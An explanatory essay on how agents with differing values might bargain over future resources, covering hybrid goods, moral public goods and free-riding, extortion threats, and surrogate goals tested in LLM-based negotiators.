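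Overconfidence can use up the surplus. If Theo and Nina each believe they have a 60% chance of winning, each expects 48% from the contest, and an equal division still satisfies both. If each believes the chance is 70%, each expects 56%, and no division can satisfy both. In this example, an equal division satisfies both only if neither believes their chance is above 62.5%.

Tomasik sees similar waste in politics. He quotes Toby Ord's 2008 proposal that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate should withdraw offsetting amounts of spending and give the money to a cause both support. He suspects this hasn't caught on because each side thinks its own money is more effective, or because the less effective side won't accept a ratio other than one to one, since that would mean admitting it is less effective. Donors may also care more about showing which side they are on than about changing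 policy.

The surplus shrinks as the contest goes on, since neither side can recover what it has spent. Once one side has won, it has no selfish reason to share. Forethought therefore suggests that powers such as the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which would otherwise win. A reader replied that powerful parties have often broken deals. This is a serious problem for Theo and Nina, because the winner would give up half of everything by keeping the agreement.

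### Hybrid goods

Theo and Nina could do better than a peaceful division if one use of resources scored highly by both their standards. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. For example, someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise.

Suppose each party owns one galaxy, and the hybrid is worth a fraction h of the ideal use by both parties' standards. If each party puts its own galaxy to its ideal use, each gets 1 unit of value. If they use both galaxies for the hybrid, each gets 2h. The hybrid is better if h is above 0.5, and it can at most double what each party gets. With n equal parties, the limit is n times as much, but a hundredfold gain would require one good that was nearly ideal by 100 different standards. Forethought doesn't expect such a good to exist in most cases.

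A hybrid can also be better for one side than for the other. Suppose its value is a on Theo's view and b on Nina's, and Theo contributes a fraction t of the resources for it while Nina contributes the rest. Theo gains if a is greater than t, and Nina gains if b is greater than 1 − t. Some t satisfies both conditions whenever a + b is greater than 1.

In another of Tomasik's examples, one agent wants only staples and another, twice as powerful, wants only paperclips. By default, the staple maker would get a third of all resources. Suppose it discovers a way to fit paperclips inside staples without using extra resources. If each unit of resources spent on these staples also yields half as many paperclips as a unit spent on paperclips alone, a + b is 1.5. The staple maker can now ask for more than a third of resources in return for including the paperclips. Under the Nash solution, it gets half,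 and the paperclip maker's value also rises, from 67% to 75% of its maximum.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect few hybrid goods between views that each want one exact arrangement of matter. If Theo's ideal arrangement is far better than almost every other, then most changes that would make it suit Nina would destroy most of its value to him. A compromise worth 30% of the ideal to each of them would be worse than using their galaxies separately. This argument assumes that value is concentrated in a few arrangements, and the evidence for that is thin. The argument also applies less to people who care about different features of the same thing, and bliss and wisdom may be such features.

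Similar views can gain less from trade than dissimilar ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both value worship, but of different gods, and they agree that nobody can worship both at once. Claudia cares mostly about the environment, so either of them could probably find a compromise with her, such as worshipping in a protected forest.

The result can be good even when the gains from trade are small. Suppose Theo and Nina each value the other's favourite experiences at 60% of their own. An equal division then gives each of them 0.8, with 0.5 from their own galaxies and 0.3 from the other's. Every division has a total value of 1.6, so they still can't both gain by moving galaxies between them, but both are much better off than if they considered each other's galaxies worthless.

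### Moral public goods

With more people, a shared good can be worth funding even if each person values it only slightly. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that we might all be willing to help relieve poverty "provided everyone else did".

Christiano (2020) named the idea in *Moral public goods* and imagined a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Suppose each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, and each noble cares as much about their own wellbeing as about that of all the peasants combined. A dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares about each peasant only a millionth as much as about themselves. A noble therefore values giving away a dollar only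 a hundredth as much as keeping it. But if a tax moves a dollar from every noble to the peasants, each noble values the result ten times as much as the dollar they lost.

Forethought applies the same reasoning to space. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, and each values a galaxy of simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of some shared good, such as a flourishing civilisation. No one values anyone else's copies. If everyone makes copies, each person gets a value of 1. If everyone funds the shared good, each person gets 1,000, because there are a million galaxies of it, each worth a thousandth.

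The arithmetic is the same as for hybrid goods. Two people both gain by switching to a shared good if each values it more than half as much as their own project, and a million people all gain if each values it more than a millionth as much. This works even with linear returns, because people are switching to something everyone values rather than dividing resources among rival projects.

#### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

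Forethought's main example adds a shared good to the earlier example about basics and copies. Each person's value is √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g, where x and y are their own spending on basics and copies, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend.

| Who controls the money | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | $100 trillion, less $400 | $0 |
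| Everyone equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Without coordination, a dollar spent on copies always adds more value (0.025) than a dollar given to the shared good, so each person spends the first $400 of their $10,000 on basics, as before, and the rest on copies. With coordination, each dollar a person gives to the shared good comes with a dollar from every other person, so it adds 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, twice what a dollar of copies adds. Basics add less than that per dollar after the first $100, so each person spends $100 on basics and gives the other $9,900 to the shared good. Each person's total value rises from 260 to 505.

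People in this example value copies five billion times as much as the shared good, so coordination among fewer than five billion people would achieve nothing. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. If so, spreading power widely could greatly increase funding for shared goods, even if nobody became less selfish.

#### Free-riding and taxes

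Each person would still prefer to let everyone else provide the shared good. In the example with a million galaxies, someone who keeps making copies while the rest contribute gains a full unit of value from the copies and loses only a thousandth of a unit from the shared good. If everyone reasons this way, each ends up with 1 unit instead of 1,000.

Governments solve this problem by taxing people, but people may then have to pay for things they don't value, while the majority ignores what a minority wants. Forethought still considers taxation the best approach available, and favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax. It is less hopeful about social pressure, which probably works only in communities of up to a few thousand people.

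Voluntary contracts seem fairer but are hard to design. Under an assurance contract, people pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, a single refusal cancels the deal. If 90% is enough, each person can hope the others will reach the threshold without them.

Forethought calculates how often such a contract would succeed if everyone signed with the same probability and no one could do better by changing their own probability. With 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as copies, each signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.1% as much, it succeeds 99% of the time. But if they value it only 0.001% as much, it almost never succeeds, although each signer would get $900 of value for $1.

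People might even change their values to avoid paying. Someone who expects to be offered a contract could stop caring about the shared good, so that the organisers would leave them out and ask others to pay. Organisers could respond by requiring a contribution from everyone who had ever cared, but people might change their values before the organisers committed to this. Forethought hasn't ruled out a solution with several rounds, in which people could see who had contributed earlier.

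A more speculative mechanism could get shared goods funded without a government. If the universe contains vast numbers of distant agents who reason as we do, then our choice to fund a shared good is evidence that they will do the same. Someone who counts this evidence as a reason to act can't hope to free-ride, because their refusal would suggest that the others were refusing too. This reasoning could lead even a dictator to fund shared goods. However, it requires a controversial theory of rational choice, and Forethought's writers disagree about how large the benefit would be.

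#### Where the argument fails

The case for spreading power depends on the shape of people's returns to resources. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of all resources, and each values √x + √g, where x is spending on their own projects and g is total spending on a shared good. Without coordination, about 1% of resources go to the shared good. A single dictator with the same values would spend 50% on it, and 100 people who coordinated would spend 99%. Spreading power without a way to coordinate can therefore make things worse, because many people's private wants take more resources to satisfy than one person's.

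In some cases, spreading power reduces funding for a shared good even when people coordinate. Suppose each person needs one unit of resources to fully satisfy their private wants, and values a unit spent on the shared good 1/2,000 as much as satisfying those wants. With 2,000 units in total, a dictator spends one unit privately and 1,999 on the shared good. A thousand people who coordinate prefer to satisfy their private wants first, which leaves 1,000 units for the shared good.

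Coordination also makes no difference to people who spend fixed shares of their budgets on private and shared goods. If most people do this now, as Forethought thinks, then the preferences in Forethought's main example are uncommon.

People may also coordinate on something less widely shared than Forethought hopes. Suppose a billion nationalists value their nation's benefit 100 times as much as a good that all 10 billion people share. Each nationalist then gets ten times as much value from joining the other nationalists as from joining everyone. Groups could also fund things that others consider worthless or bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

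It is also unclear how much people want these goods. A reader of *Moral public goods* argued that if people truly wanted a world without extreme poverty, they would try harder to organise contributions, so their donations may be more about feeling or seeming good. Countries do cooperate on aid, for example through the World Bank, but the objection is a reason not to assume that people would jointly pay for every widely praised goal.

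### Threats

Bargaining can also leave people worse off than if they had never met. Suppose Victor wants to fill galaxies with monuments and doesn't care about suffering. He commits to using 1% of all resources to create miserable minds unless Theo gives him another 8%. If that much misery is ten times as bad for Theo as the same amount of happiness is good, Theo would lose 10% of his maximum value if Victor carried out the threat, so he has reason to give in. Victor gains 8% if Theo gives in and loses 1% if he carries out the threat, so making it is worthwhile for him if the chance that Theo will give in is above one in nine.

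If Theo always gives in, nobody carries out a threat, but he can still lose most of his resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with the correct moral view may be especially vulnerable, since they may be less willing to threaten others. Victor could also threaten to destroy or withhold something good. This worries Moorhouse and MacAskill less, because directly causing harm usually puts more pressure on the victim with the same resources.

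The damage from executed threats depends heavily on how much weight a view gives to bads relative to goods. Forethought considers a future in which executed threats use 1% of all resources and the other 99% is put to ideal use. If goods and bads count equally, the future still has 98% of its maximum value. If bads count 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. On that view, even threats that use just 0.1% of resources subtract 10% of the maximum, which would cancel everything Theo gained by dividing the galaxies with Nina instead of fighting.

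Moorhouse and MacAskill combine these points to estimate whether trade would achieve most of the possible value according to different kinds of view. They assume that people carry out some threats, which use a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| Type of view | Would trade achieve most of the possible value? |
|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, goods and bads count together, and bads have moderate weight | Likely |
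| Value has a ceiling, goods and bads count together, and bads have heavy weight | Unlikely |
| Value has a ceiling, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely; the future is probably worth nothing at best |
| Value has no ceiling, and bads have moderate weight | Uncertain; unlikely unless the view is unusually compatible with others |
| Value has no ceiling, and bads have heavy weight | Unlikely |

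They think that if nobody carried out threats, trade would fail only on linear views. Preventing threats therefore matters most to people who are otherwise easy to satisfy. Theo and Nina would still want the same galaxies.

Moral public goods can make threats more effective, since others can threaten a whole group by threatening a goal its members share. Forethought doesn't think this would leave the group worse off overall by its own standards, but it could be bad for people who care mainly about preventing the worst outcomes.

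#### What could prevent threats

Laws already forbid many kinds of extortion but leave some harmful threats legal. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as a sign that it may be hard to distinguish such threats objectively from ordinary bargaining. They also doubt that every party would accept a system that reliably banned these threats, or that such a system would last.

Another approach is to make threats less harmful when people carry them out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) discusses giving an AI negotiator an extra goal that its owner doesn't share. For example, Theo's AI could treat Victor's wasting 1% of all resources as just as bad as his using them to create misery. Victor could then threaten to waste the resources and be as likely to get what he wanted as if he had threatened to create misery. If the AI refused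 and he carried out the threat, Theo would lose nothing.

This works only if Victor believes the AI really cares about the substitute. He also has no reason to switch, since both threats are equally effective. Theo could give him one by making his AI slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. Even then, the method does nothing to stop extortion, because Theo would still give in as often as before.

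Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea on language models in 101 scenarios. Each included an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and they wanted the model to respond to both the same way. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. In a three-step method, the model detected the threat to burn money, translated it into an ordinary threat, and responded to the translation without seeing the original. This method worked about as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, and the researchers didn't test whether a real opponent would believe in the substitute goal.

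Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, an agreement that leaves no one worse off however the parties would otherwise have behaved. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate a more general version with the game of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. The players agree to play a symbolic game, then take actions and make payments that depend on its result.

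| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Each new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5. If both dare, for example, they draw lots, with a five-in-twelve chance of a real crash. Otherwise, both swerve. Because every payoff moves halfway toward the same number, neither player has a reason to choose differently from before. Both can therefore accept the agreement even if each expects to win the original game.

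Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such improvements exist in almost every game in which the players' total payoff can vary, provided the players can bet with an outsider. The total is constant when Theo and Nina divide galaxies peacefully, so that division offers no such improvement. If their dispute could end in war or a carried-out threat, the total can vary, and they could agree to make those outcomes less destructive without first agreeing who would win. But both would have to be able to bind themselves to the agreement, and there may be no outsider to bet with if everyone with resources is already part of the dispute.
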